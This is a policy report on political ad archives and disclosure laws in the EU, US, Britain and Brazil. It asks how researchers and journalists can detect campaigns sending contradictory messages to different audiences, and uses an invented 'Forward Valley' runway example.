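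The abstract describes the result as a male share six points higher, which is double the actual difference. If men's share of the viewers rises from 53% to 56%, women's falls from 47% to 44%, so the gap between them grows by six points. The regression controls for targeting by age, but apparently not by interest. If populist parties more often pick interests that men tend to have, part of the gap comes from the parties' own targeting. Still, the German results point the same way, and software that looks for the people most likely to respond is unlikely to find equal numbers of men and women for every party.

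Meta's public ad archive can make it look as if a party chose different audiences for contradictory ads when it did not. Suppose a party runs two ads with no targeting, one promising to protect petrol cars and the other to phase them out. Meta's software would probably learn who liked each one, and after a week the public record might show the first going mostly to older men and the second mostly to younger women. The party did contradict itself, but Meta separated the audiences, and only the Ad Targeting Dataset would show that the party had left its settings open.

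### Music, films and ZIP codes

Targeting data also needs interpretation, because a sponsor can reach a group without naming it. Facebook removed its ethnic categories in August 2020, and in January 2022 it removed options that referred to sensitive subjects such as race, religion, health and political affiliation. Sapiezynski and colleagues investigated whether political advertisers were getting around these restrictions with proxies, which are seemingly neutral criteria that pick out the same people. For example, most Facebook users with an interest in country music are white, and most with an interest in R&B are Black.

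In the five weeks before the 2022 midterms, political advertisers used over 19,000 different interests, behaviours and demographic categories to target ads. The researchers could hardly judge so many by name, and names can mislead, so they assembled audiences of people who shared a party or a race and used Facebook's own advertising tools to see how common each interest was in each audience. They also checked which Facebook pages were popular among people with each interest, and looked up the political leaning of the related websites. The two methods largely agreed, and neither required buying an ad.

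Advertisers on both sides spent millions of dollars targeting or excluding people by interests with a strong racial or partisan skew. One such interest, "The Breakfast Club (movie)", mostly picks out Black users. The researchers suspect that Facebook confuses the 1985 film with a radio show of the same name. Advertisers can use the category despite the mistake, but anyone searching the targeting data for words that sound racial would miss it.

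Google doesn't let political advertisers target people by interests, so on YouTube they target by location instead. In the 2025 election for governor of New Jersey, a super PAC called Change NJ supported the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, with ads attacking his Democratic opponent, Mikie Sherrill. In four rounds of YouTube ads that summer, the group excluded women, people aged 45 and over, Passaic County and 17 municipalities. Those municipalities were 82% non-white, compared with 48% for the state, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who this GOP group wants — and doesn’t want — to see its N.J*. The newspaper also found in YouTube's data that the four rounds cost roughly $54,000 and that viewers saw them about 3.35 million times.

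In September the PAC included Passaic County in the audience for a different ad, about utility bills. The county has one of the state's largest Hispanic populations, and it voted for Biden in 2020 and Trump in 2024. A spokesman said the PAC was responding to new information about the race and that its budget was also a factor.

It is hard to infer a motive from a list of places. According to the Inquirer's figures, only 10% of voters in the 17 municipalities were Republicans, compared with 25% statewide, so a PAC choosing places by party alone, without regard to race, could have drawn up much the same list. Future Coalition's lists were easier to interpret because its ads discussed Israel and Jewish voters.

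The spokesman also said that YouTube accounted for only about 20% of the PAC's video budget, and that the PAC was reaching non-white voters through platforms that target more precisely and don't share their ad data publicly. Anyone checking whether Change NJ told white and non-white voters different things would therefore have had data on one group and very little on the other.

### Ads that never got the label

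Sponsors have to declare that an ad is political, and most political advertisers on Facebook do. To examine what happens when advertisers don't, Le Pochat and colleagues collected 33.8 million ads between July 2020 and February 2021 from the 215,030 pages that had run at least one political ad. They aimed to check every page once a day, because Facebook removed ads it didn't class as political from its library as soon as they stopped running.

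Facebook also flagged about 72,700 ads as undeclared political ads within two weeks of their first appearance. The researchers estimated that 55% of these were not political. Facebook missed another 116,963 ads from clearly political advertisers, such as candidates and parties, who had to declare every ad they ran. On these numbers, it caught only 22% of the undeclared political ads. It missed 0.85% of ads from clearly political pages in the United States and as many as 45% in other countries.

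When Facebook catches an undeclared ad, it takes the ad down and archives it with a note that it ran without a disclaimer, but the sponsor's name is still missing. Undeclared ads that Facebook misses disappear from public view. In both cases, a sponsor with something to hide is better off not declaring the ad.

The true number of missing ads was probably higher, because the audit left out pages where advertisers had declared no ads political and Facebook had flagged none. But the figures are more than five years old, and Meta may have improved since then. More recently, Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) reports that a few hundred ads mentioning German parties got past Meta's EU ban on political ads in the months before September's state election in Saxony-Anhalt. The ads reached few people, and hardly any came from official campaigns.

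Better software would solve only part of the problem, because people disagree about which ads are political. Sosnovik and Goga (2021), in *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads*, analysed about 54,600 Facebook ads that volunteers had voted on while browsing. A majority called about 84% of the ads political, but on more than half of the ads at least one volunteer disagreed with the rest. Of the ads that advertisers had declared political, only 83% were considered political by most volunteers. The disagreements were mainly about social issues.

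Platforms also differ in which ads they classify as political. Meta's category includes social issues such as immigration and health, while Google's covers elections. A group might run one ad that praises a candidate's support for a new mine, and another that calls the mine a disaster without mentioning her. If the group declares its ads honestly, Meta will keep both for seven years. Google would treat only the first as an election ad. It would keep the second among ordinary ads, with no spending figures or list of places, so the contradiction would be hard to notice. After 365 days, only the first ad would remain.

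### Records that disappear

Meta removes an ad from its library's political records if it later decides the ad was not political. The Ad Targeting Dataset has a table of these removals, so approved researchers can at least see that an ad was removed. Meta removes the rest after seven years, so ads from the 2018 American midterms should have disappeared by the end of 2025, and those from the 2020 presidential election will start to disappear in 2027.

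In November 2024, Google announced that it would stop carrying political ads in the European Union before new EU rules took effect in October 2025 (Kroeber-Riel, 2024, *An update on political advertising in the European Union*). The following year, it said it would close its EU political ads report in September. Past election ads would "remain publicly accessible" in the Ads Transparency Center, subject to its retention policies (Google, 2025, *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)*).

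On 28 September 2025, Liz Carolan, who writes an Irish newsletter about technology and politics, noticed that all 27 EU countries, including Ireland, had disappeared from the political section of Google's Ads Transparency Center. The records went back to 2018. They showed each ad's targeting and cost, and the candidate or party it was for, according to 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries*. Carolan (2025) urged Google in The Irish Times to reverse the decision.

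Google had not restored its archive of EU political ads when NetLab UFRJ ran its tests. The lab could still download EU ads that ran between June 2023 and November 2025, presumably including some of the old political ads. But nothing marks an ad as political, each entry leads only to a link, and only 9 in a sample of 100 named a payer. The website shows EU ads from only the past 365 days, so the last of the political ads should have dropped out by autumn 2026. At best, Google has kept its promise to keep the ads available in a form that hardly anyone could use. A researcher who knew an advertiser's name might find some of its ads from 2023 onwards. Earlier ads appear to be no longer publicly available.

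Meta also stopped carrying political ads in the EU in October 2025, and Carolan feared that it would erase its archive too. Meta seems not to have done so immediately. *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025), which the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc published a month later, condemns Google's deletion and still uses Meta's spending reports.

Very little has replaced these records. AlgoSoc followed 65 campaigns in the October 2025 Dutch election, relying on advertisers' own reports, and found that 22 had not said which media they used. The EU's repository opened only on 12 October 2026, as a voluntary pilot, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026).

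### Reading an opposed pair

Suppose a group called Forward Valley runs two Facebook ads in Michigan about a candidate for Congress. One tells people who live under a flight path that she will stop a new runway. The other tells people who work in the business district that she will get it built. The group, the candidate and the entries below are invented, but the fields are real.

| Field | First ad | Second ad | Who can see it |
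|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "She'll stop the runway" | "She'll get the runway built" | Anybody |
| Page and sponsor | Forward Valley | Forward Valley | Anybody |
| Dates | 5 to 20 October | 8 to 25 October | Anybody |
| Spending | $1,000 to $5,000 | $1,000 to $5,000 | Anybody |
| Audience by region | Michigan, 100% | Michigan, 100% | Anybody |
| Audience by age | Mostly over 55 | Mostly 25 to 44 | Anybody |
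| Places targeted | Two ZIP codes by the airport | Three ZIP codes downtown | Approved researchers |

The text, sponsor and dates are enough to show that one group made two incompatible claims in the same weeks. Anyone who searched the ad library for "runway" would find both ads.

The public fields don't show that Forward Valley meant to keep the two groups apart. Both ads reached only Michigan, and the algorithm might have caused the difference in age. The ZIP codes would show whether the separation was deliberate, but approved researchers would not have them until November, and then only for ads that started by 21 October. If the second ad had run in Ohio, the regional percentages would have shown the split, as they would for a campaign like Future Coalition's that divided its audiences by state.

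The ZIP codes would be public on YouTube. But a keyword search wouldn't work there, so somebody would have to look up Forward Valley by name and watch both videos. A reporter who has heard of the group could do that quickly, but someone who hasn't is unlikely to do it.

Sponsors are most likely to target by place, and elaborate targeting is rare. AlgoSoc reports that in the median election only 7.06% of spending went to ads with three or more targeting criteria. But ZIP codes might not help if Forward Valley used custom audiences. It could upload one list of people who had signed a petition against the runway and another of people who had signed one for it, and target all of Michigan both times. Even an approved researcher would then see the same places and a "yes" in the custom audience column for both ads. The researcher could see that the texts conflicted, but not how the two lists differed.

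A campaign could put two contradictory promises into one ad and let Meta choose which one each person sees. Meta's archive lists every text of an ad that runs in several versions, so a reader would find both promises in the same entry. But Meta publishes a single set of audience percentages for the whole ad, so the reader couldn't tell who had seen which promise. The targeting data wouldn't help, because both versions would have the same settings. If the ad had thousands of texts instead of two, the reader would also struggle to find the conflicting pair.

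In those cases the archive still contains the contradiction. It wouldn't if Forward Valley reworded the second ad to say that a runway means jobs, left out the candidate, linked to a page about her support for the runway, and didn't declare the ad as political. Unless Meta caught it, the ad would disappear from the library on 25 October, and anyone who looked in November would think the group had consistently opposed the runway. The result would be much the same if the group paid for the second ad under another name or made the second promise by text message.

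## What must platforms and campaigns make public?

Meta and Google publish much of what is in their ad archives by choice. Where no law requires an archive, a company can cut it back or close it, and one of a sponsor's contradictory messages can disappear without anyone breaking a rule. Legislators in several places have tried to change this, mainly so that voters can see who is paying to influence them. Some of their laws would let an outsider compare opposed messages from one source, though none forbids a campaign from contradicting itself. Forward Valley, the invented group that promised some voters a runway and promised others to stop it, is a useful test of these laws.

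### Every ad on a large platform

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, sets the widest requirement to archive ads. Article 39 covers every ad, political or not, on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The text, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*, requires each company to keep a public repository that people can search by several criteria and programs can query. Each ad must stay there until a year after it last ran. An entry must include the ad's content, the names of the sponsor and the payer, the dates it ran, the main criteria the advertiser used to include or exclude particular groups, and the number of people the ad reached.

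Forward Valley hid its second promise by not declaring the ad political. That wouldn't work here, because the repository has to include commercial ads as well as political ones. A search for the group's name would bring up both runway ads, and the targeting criteria would show that they went to different places. Uploaded lists of people would still be a problem, because a platform could probably satisfy the law by recording only that the group had used one.

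Article 39(3) makes an exception for ads that a platform removes as illegal or against its own terms. The repository must leave out the ad's content, sponsor and payer, and give the reason for the removal instead. This is sensible for a scam or a stolen photograph, but it works badly when a platform's terms forbid political ads, because removing an ad also takes the evidence out of public view.

The European Commission, which enforces these duties for the largest platforms, issued its first DSA fine on 5 December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: a misleading blue checkmark, an opaque and unreliable ad repository, and barriers to researchers. The Commission found that the repository's entries lacked the ad's content and the payer's legal name, so nobody could have used them to compare two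 messages. X had 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the repository and researchers' access, according to PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations*.

TikTok settled instead. The Commission told TikTok in May 2025 that its ad repository appeared to break the law, and on the day it fined X, it accepted TikTok's commitments to fix this, as European Interest's *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency in advertising* reports. TikTok has to show each ad as users saw it, including the links, and publish the advertiser's targeting choices. TikTok bans political ads, but its repository covers all ads, so a political ad that got past the ban should be visible there until TikTok removed it.

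Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers vetted by a national regulator require a very large platform to provide non-public data, including data that the repositories leave out, for work on serious risks to society, such as risks to elections. This route opened in October 2025. A university team could use it to request data on how far Forward Valley's two uploaded lists overlapped, which no public record would show. But the platform can object that the request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and the dispute could easily last longer than the campaign.

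A separate rule, Article 40(12), gives researchers, including those at non-profits, quicker access to data that is already public on a platform. Most reporters can't use either route. X broke Article 40(12) too, and in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also done so.

### The EU's rules for political ads

The European Union adopted a second law, Regulation 2024/900, for political advertising, and most of it took effect on 10 October 2025. It covers messages spread "by any means", including on paper, if they come from a political actor or are meant to influence a vote or legislation. The sponsor must tell the firm selling the advertising that the ad is political. The regulation exempts opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and it does not regulate the content of ads.

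Every political ad must carry a label and either a transparency notice or a clear pointer to one. The notice names the sponsor, anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and whoever paid if that was someone else. It also gives the amount spent and says whether the money came from inside the EU. If an online ad used personal data for targeting, the sponsor or platform must also disclose which groups it targeted, the criteria for including and excluding people, the reasons for choosing them, and whether an AI system did the targeting. Forward Valley would have to explain publicly why it targeted people downtown with its pro-runway ad.

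The regulation also restricts targeting. Online political ads may use personal data only if it came directly from the person concerned, who must have consented explicitly and separately to its use for political advertising. Profiling by sensitive characteristics such as religion is forbidden even with consent. The preamble extends this ban to characteristics the advertiser has inferred, correctly or not. Future Coalition used ZIP codes as a stand-in for religion, which would probably have been illegal in the EU. It could still have used billboards, or bought space on a local news site that showed every reader the same ad.

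These limits also apply to ad delivery. A platform needs people's explicit consent to use their personal data in an algorithm that decides who is most likely to respond to a political ad. For a company like Meta, this is a much bigger change than publishing a few more fields, since its advertising business depends on that algorithm.

The ads and notices are meant to go into one public European repository, which must keep them for seven years after the ads last ran. Very large platforms must supply theirs as soon as they are published, and other online publishers within 72 hours. So far only the repository's voluntary pilot has opened.

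Even a complete repository might fail the runway test under its technical rules. The regulation calls for public access to the ads themselves, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026) requires only information that identifies each ad, its language, the contents of the transparency notice, and a permanent link where one is available. According to the preamble, the identifying information could be the ad's text, an automatic transcript or a unique number. If publishers supply numbers instead of text and their links stop working, a search for "runway" will find nothing. Somebody who already suspects Forward Valley will still be able to find its name, spending and targets, but not what its ads said.

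### Asking the people who made the ads

Article 17 of the regulation also lets journalists, vetted researchers, election observers, public-interest groups and political actors, including rival parties, request records from any firm that sells political advertising services. These requests don't depend on the repository. The firm must keep the records for seven years and, in most cases, provide them free of charge. They cover the ads or campaigns it worked on, the sponsor and the price. The regulation isn't limited to online ads, so a reporter could request records from a printer or a bulk-texting company.

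The deadline is a serious weakness. A firm has up to a month to answer a journalist, even just before an election, while a national authority can demand the same information within 48 hours in the last month of a campaign. The journalist also has to know which firm to ask. And the right applies only to firms that provide a service, normally for payment, so journalists can't use it when a party sends its own texts.

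A party's email newsletter to members and subscribers is exempt from the regulation's targeting limits, but only if the party doesn't use personal data to select "the recipients and the messages they receive". A party that sends pensioners and students different versions is therefore subject to the consent rules. Of all the regulation's rules, this one comes closest to addressing the practice of telling different audiences different things, but it only restricts the use of data and doesn't require the party to publish either version.

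It's unclear how the regulation applies to chatbots. If a campaign paid a company to text voters, the opening message would presumably be a political ad and need a label, but each of the bot's replies might or might not count as another ad, with its own notice and its own place in the repository. A separate EU law, the AI Act, classifies AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as keeping logs, though the logs would be for regulators and not the public. Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026) report in *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that both the Parliament and the member states' governments wanted to postpone the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027.

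### After Meta and Google left

Google and Meta both stopped carrying EU political ads before the regulation took full effect. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) cites "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Meta says it would have had to offer a product that didn't work for advertisers or users, with no guarantee that regulators would accept it. Google mainly objected that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably to huge numbers of ads. Bressanelli and Bernardi note that some people question whether a company with Google's resources was really unable to comply.

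Civil society groups also fear that the definition could cover ordinary advocacy, since it includes messages designed to influence legislation. This is the European form of the free-speech objection, and it's reasonable. A charity that campaigns on housing has to work out whether its ads are political, and may decide to say less. The Commission's guidelines help with their test of a "clear and substantive link" between the message and a vote or law, but applying it still takes judgment. Who Targets Me, a British group that monitors political ads, supports transparency rules but thinks the EU went too far by adding limits on targeting. It believes the platforms would probably have stayed under a narrower law.

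The seven-year rule protected almost none of the companies' records because of when they left. Meta stopped on 6 October 2025, four days before the rule took effect, and Google had closed its EU political ads report the month before. The only general duty covering older ads was the DSA's, which lasts a year and doesn't require a separate political section, so Google apparently broke no archive law when it removed seven years of political records from view. Meta has its own seven-year limit, and its oldest EU records were due to start disappearing in April 2026, according to Who Targets Me's *The disappearing ad library*.

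Hungary's election on 12 April 2026 showed some of what can replace official ads. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a brief for the Commission by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), draws largely on the work of Hungarian journalists and monitors. It reports that a movement linked to Megafon, a pro-government influencer network, placed 183 political ads on Facebook and Instagram between October and late March, spending at least about €200,000. Meta eventually recognised 84% of the ads as political, but many had reached large audiences by then. Meta took down individual ads but did not stop the movement from advertising, and the movement resubmitted removed ads with small changes.

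A Facebook profile created on 30 March under the name "Spingler Károly", with a photograph of a Russian businessman, ran at least 34 ads for about €5,000. Meta removed many of these, but 6.8 million users had already seen them, according to the brief. That figure more likely counts views than users, since the country has fewer than 10 million people.

In the Pest 5 constituency, pages with opposition-style branding used AI-generated videos to promote candidates of two small opposition parties against the candidate of Tisza, the main opposition party. Both small parties denied any connection to the pages. This resembles Future Coalition's Michigan campaign, in which praise for a candidate came from people who presumably wanted her to lose. An outsider trying to trace the pages' other messages would have had no reliable sponsor name to search for.

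These cases are known because Meta evidently leaves many of the ads it catches in its library. Google does not show ads that broke its ban, and Liberties found it nearly impossible to reconstruct their content after removal, so Liberties gives no verdict on YouTube in Hungary. It recommends that the European repository include ads that platforms have removed. Regulation 2024/900 already requires publishers to keep the notice for a removed political ad available. This would preserve the sponsor's name, but not necessarily the ad's text. Bressanelli and Bernardi argue that the Commission should insist on this requirement for ads that get past the platforms' bans.

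Enforcement has so far depended heavily on the country. The regulation allows fines of up to 6% of annual income or worldwide turnover but sets no minimum, and leaves most supervision to national authorities. In January 2026 the Hungarian justice ministry confirmed that it had designated no authority and set no penalties, according to an earlier Liberties brief. Ireland had assigned the work to three regulators in October 2025. Yet The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported that Irish politicians' ads were still running on Meta in September 2026, and that Meta rejected them when somebody pointed them out.

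A ban on political ads makes contradictory advertising harder, but the ads that remain come mostly from sponsors who have already concealed that their ads are political. The EU used to have a partial public record of honest campaigns and now has almost no record of any campaign.

### No federal archive in the United States

No federal law in the United States requires platforms to keep an archive of political ads. Television and radio stations must keep public files showing who bought political airtime, when the ads ran and what they cost, but the files don't have to include the ads themselves. Since 2023 the Federal Election Commission has required sponsors of paid online political ads to put disclaimers on them. These inform people who see the ads, but the rule doesn't create a record that others can search.

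The Honest Ads Act would have gone further. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain introduced it in October 2017, after the discovery that Russian operators had bought Facebook ads during the 2016 election. It would have required platforms with at least 50 million monthly US users to keep a public file on anyone who spent more than $500 a year on political ads. The file would have included a copy of each ad, a description of its audience, the number of views and the buyer's name. Sponsors have reintroduced the bill several times, and the House has twice passed a larger bill containing it, but the Senate has not.

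The bill would have been enough for Forward Valley's two declared ads, but it would not have covered text messages, email or chatbots, where federal rules are even weaker. A political committee must put a disclaimer on its emails if it sends more than 500 that are "substantially similar", meaning that they differ only in details such as the recipient's name or town. A committee that used a language model to write a different argument to every recipient might never reach that threshold, however many emails it sent.

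### Washington's law and the free-speech objection

Washington state has the strongest American disclosure law, and Meta has spent more than six years fighting it. Meta's *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026), a request for more time to appeal to the US Supreme Court, summarizes the law in order to attack it. Any business that sells political advertising must keep a copy of each ad and a record of its cost, dates and payer for at least five years. Online platforms must also record the characteristics of the audiences each ad targeted and reached. Anyone may ask for these records, and the business must provide them within 48 hours.

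The law applies to more than platforms. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026) says the law covers everyone from "Mom-and-Pop print shops" to the world's largest companies, so it should also cover a firm that sends bulk texts. The table compares Washington's law with the two EU laws. It assumes that Forward Valley ran its first promise as an ordinary political ad and sent the second in one of four ways.

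| Second promise | DSA repository | EU political ads regulation | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared political ad | Public for a year | Public for seven years, once the repository is working fully | On request for five years |
| Undeclared ad | Public for a year, unless the platform removes it | Missing, unless the publisher finds out | On request, if the platform can identify it |
| Bulk text by a paid firm | Not covered | Some records on request, within a month | On request, within 48 hours |
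| Chatbot's reply | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |

Meta, Google and Yahoo banned political ads in Washington in 2018 rather than comply. Political ads still appeared on Facebook, and three people asked Meta for records, one of them for every political ad shown in the state since 2016. Meta did not provide everything in time. The state sued in 2020, and the trial court counted 822 violations, one for each ad in each request. The penalty of $10,000 per violation, tripled as punishment, came to about $24.7 million, and legal fees and other costs raised the total to about $35 million.

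The state's Supreme Court upheld the judgment on 18 June 2026, though its nine justices split into three groups of three. Six agreed that Meta was liable and that the law did not violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The other three would have sent the case back for more evidence on the burden of complying. They accepted the trial court's way of counting violations but thought the penalty unconstitutionally large. Three of the six who found Meta liable thought the trial court had counted too many violations. With no majority to uphold or overturn the penalty, it stood by default. Justice Elena Kagan gave Meta until 15 November to file an appeal, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *No. 26A290* (2026).

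Meta objects that the law puts the burden on the wrong party. A candidate who has to disclose something still wants to be heard, but a platform earns little from political ads and will stop selling them if the duties are costly and the fines large. Candidates who can't afford television then lose the most. In 2019 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from newspapers about a Maryland law, which it said "burdens too much and furthers too little". MediaPost's *Tech Industry Backs Meta In Battle Over Political Ads* reports that industry groups told the Washington court that the state's law "promotes only silence".

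Justice Helen Whitener answered for three justices that Washington's disclosure law might affect Meta's motivation to carry political speech but did not prevent it from doing so, according to MediaPost's *Washington Court Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Political Ads*. Supporters of the law, including the League of Women Voters in *Good Government Groups Defend Washington State Disclosure Law, Facing Opposition from Meta*, add that the US Supreme Court has upheld campaign disclosure for decades. The court has usually reasoned that voters benefit from knowing who is speaking to them.

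Much of what states can require platforms to disclose depends on whether courts still accept informing voters as a sufficient reason. Meta argues that only preventing corruption can justify burdens on political speech, and that the demographics of an ad's audience have nothing to do with corruption. The second point is probably true. But outsiders need those demographics to tell whether a sponsor sent contradictory messages to different people, and a ruling that accepted Meta's argument would make them the hardest data for any state to require.

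Meta's objection has held up well as a prediction, since it and Google did leave, first in Washington and then in the EU, but it is weaker as an argument about cost. Meta concedes that its Ad Library already contains much of what Washington requires, and it has collected targeting data on political ads for years. The law mainly adds a short deadline, open-ended requests from anybody and a fine for every ad. A state could drop most of that and require a standard public archive, which would be more useful for comparing messages than a right to request records from Facebook by email.

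California comes closer to this. Platforms must keep a public record of ads from any political committee that has spent $500 or more with them in a year. The record must include a copy of each ad and its approximate number of views, and platforms must keep it for at least four years. They don't have to record the audience, so if Forward Valley were registered as a committee, the record would include its two texts but not who had received which.

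### Labels for AI

State legislatures have been much quicker to regulate AI in campaign ads than to require archives. A 2026 count found 29 such state laws. Most require a label on realistic AI-made images, audio or video, or ban deceptive ones for a set period before an election. These laws respond to fake footage of candidates, and they face free-speech objections of their own. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive AI election material under the First Amendment, partly because it also restricted satire.

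None of these laws helps much with contradictory messages. Viewers can learn from a label how the sponsor made an ad, but not what else the sponsor has said. Michigan's law, for example, covers ads that contain AI-made images, audio or video. Future Coalition would have needed a disclaimer there if it had used a synthetic narrator, but not if a human narrator had read scripts that were both written by a language model.

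California has a similar rule for chatbots. A 2019 law forbids using an undisclosed bot online to deceive people about its identity in order to influence their vote. Disclosing the bot satisfies the law, whatever the bot then promises, and no one has to keep a record of the conversation.

### Britain and Brazil

Britain's Elections Act 2022 requires digital campaign material to carry an imprint with the name and address of its promoter and of anyone on whose behalf they are promoting it. After a general election, parties must also send the Electoral Commission their spending returns, with invoices for larger payments. An invoice might show that a party paid for two batches of Facebook ads, but usually not the ads' content. No law requires an ad archive, so anyone who wants to compare two messages relies on what Meta and Google publish voluntarily. If either company stopped, as Google did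 in the EU, every ad would still carry an imprint, but only the people who received the ad would see it.

Brazil requires far more. Its Superior Electoral Court, which runs elections and writes many of their rules, decided in February 2024 that any platform selling promotion for political content must keep a repository of those ads. The repository must be searchable by keyword and show, in real time, each ad, the amount spent, who paid and the characteristics of the audience. As written, the rule would let someone find both runway ads and see which audience Forward Valley chose for each. Google responded by banning political ads in Brazil from May 2024. Meta kept selling them, so at least one large company was willing to accept a strict archive rule.

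The court also regulates private messages, mostly through prohibitions. Campaigns may not send bulk messages to people who haven't agreed to receive them, a practice that caused a scandal on WhatsApp in the 2018 presidential election. They may use chatbots if they label them, but a bot may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. Voters in Brazil should therefore know when they are talking to a machine, but they still have no way to find out what it told other people.

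## How can messages outside the archives be seen?

Researchers can ask people who received a text message, email or undeclared ad for a copy, or become recipients themselves by visiting websites, joining mailing lists or talking to a chatbot. Either way, they collect far fewer messages than an ad archive holds, so the choice of recipients matters a great deal. If the recipients are all one kind of person, the collection may contain only one side of a contradiction.

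### Volunteers' browsers

In 2017 the public had no way to look up political ads on Facebook. That September, Julia Angwin, then at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, and her team released a browser extension, a small program that can read the pages a web browser displays, so that users could share the ads Facebook showed them. As Angwin recounts in The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021), it copied ads from each volunteer's news feed, used machine learning to pick out the political ones and put them in a public database. According to ProPublica, the extension collected the advertiser's name, the ad's text, picture and link, the time, the browser's language, and whatever Facebook revealed about the targeting.

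The targeting information came from "Why am I seeing this ad?", a notice that Facebook users can open to read some of the reasons an ad reached them. Saving the notice with the ad let researchers link each message to part of its targeting. Facebook cut ProPublica off from this information in 2019. Researchers at New York University took over the project and in 2020 released a new version, Ad Observer, which also collected YouTube ads. The Markup learned from Ad Observer's records that Exxon was advertising separately to liberals and conservatives.

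The notices are incomplete because Facebook never discloses all of an advertiser's choices, and The Markup warned that the companies in its story might also have targeted other political groups. A notice can show that a sponsor targeted liberals, but not that it never sent the same ad to conservatives. To check that, researchers need many conservative volunteers, and they can't be sure they have them. According to Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*, the extension shares a user's demographic details only if the user opts in. People who install a tool for monitoring political ads are also unlikely to be typical voters.

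Two weeks before the 2020 election, Facebook sent Laura Edelson, who led the project, and her colleague Damon McCoy a letter demanding that they stop using the tool and take down their results. In August 2021 it suspended their accounts, hours after Edelson had told the company that they were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook’s Effort to Squelch Independent Research*. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. According to Edelson, these users were advertisers, whose names the company treated as private even though they need a public page to advertise on Facebook. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about friends.

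The suspension didn't stop the extension, but it cut the researchers off from Facebook's own ad library, which supplied most of the data for their public website, Ad Observatory. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists also lost the data they got through the project. The website later came back, and by 2024 Cybersecurity for Democracy, the NYU group behind it, was offering both tools again.

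However, Ad Observer has lost most of its volunteers. It had about 16,000 users in August 2021. Five years later, NYU's *Ad Observer* page in the Chrome store showed 2,000, and the page for the Firefox version showed 556 and no update since November 2022. Facebook often changes the layout of its pages, so the Firefox version may miss ads even for the people who still have it. More than 50,000 people in over fifty countries have installed a similar extension from Who Targets Me, according to SIDN fonds' *Who Targets Me?*. That averages about 1,000 people per country, and some have presumably removed it since.

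### Paid panels

Researchers can reduce self-selection bias by choosing whom to invite and paying them. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes Citizen Browser, a panel of more than 1,000 Americans. A survey company invited a nationally representative sample, and those who joined gave their age, gender, race, education, location and politics. They then installed a desktop program and signed in to Facebook through it. One to three times a day, the program opened the panelist's Facebook home page and three pages of suggested groups and pages, and saved copies. Software then removed names, comments, friends' details and private photographs. Nobody saw the raw copies, which the system deleted after a month.

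About 95% of the people invited never joined. Some distrusted the program, and others didn't have the right kind of computer. Trump won 46.9% of the national vote in 2020, but his voters made up only 28.5% of the panel that December. Hispanic people made up 5.6% of the panel but 16.4% of the population. People with no education beyond high school were also scarce, partly because the program didn't work on phones. The Markup cites a 2019 survey in which about a quarter of Black and Hispanic households, but only 12% of white ones, relied on smartphones for internet access.

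The panel could still show things that no ad archive could. It showed that Exxon had aimed at least 13 ads at lists of people built with data from LiveRamp, a data broker. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* (2021) explains how the newsroom compared groups of panelists, such as Trump voters and Biden voters, by calculating what percentage of each had been shown a given news source, story, hashtag or suggested Facebook group. After the Capitol riot, The Markup reported that very few news stories about the riot had reached both Trump voters and Biden voters.

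The same arithmetic would work for a single sponsor's ads. But as with Meta's archive, a difference between groups wouldn't show whether the sponsor or the algorithm caused it. The program saved links to public videos but not the videos themselves, so it would have missed the narration in Future Coalition's ads. Facebook could also interfere without suspending anybody. According to Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users*, a change to Facebook's code made collection difficult for a time.

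In *Do Online Ads Sway Voters?*, Chu, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2023) followed Dutch voters from 10 January to 28 March 2021, a period that included the general election on 17 March. They surveyed participants four times and used an extension to record every ad in their Facebook feeds. Of the 781 survey participants, 596 installed the extension and 505 supplied usable data from both sources. Those 505 received 8,703 political ads, or about 17 each. The researchers left one participant out of their main analysis because that person had received 1,102 of the ads, an eighth of the total.

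Voters who received one more ad from a party had 8.4% higher odds of voting for it, after adjusting for their earlier choice. This may be partly because parties targeted people who were already warming to them. Chu and colleagues counted the ads but didn't compare what a party told different people, although the extension saved the text and the survey recorded each person's age, education and politics.

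The Dutch sample was also lopsided. People under 34 made up about 17% of it, compared with 46% of Dutch Facebook users, and 60% of the participants were men. The researchers identified political ads by matching advertisers against Facebook's own list of political advertisers, so they would have missed any sponsor that had never declared an ad.

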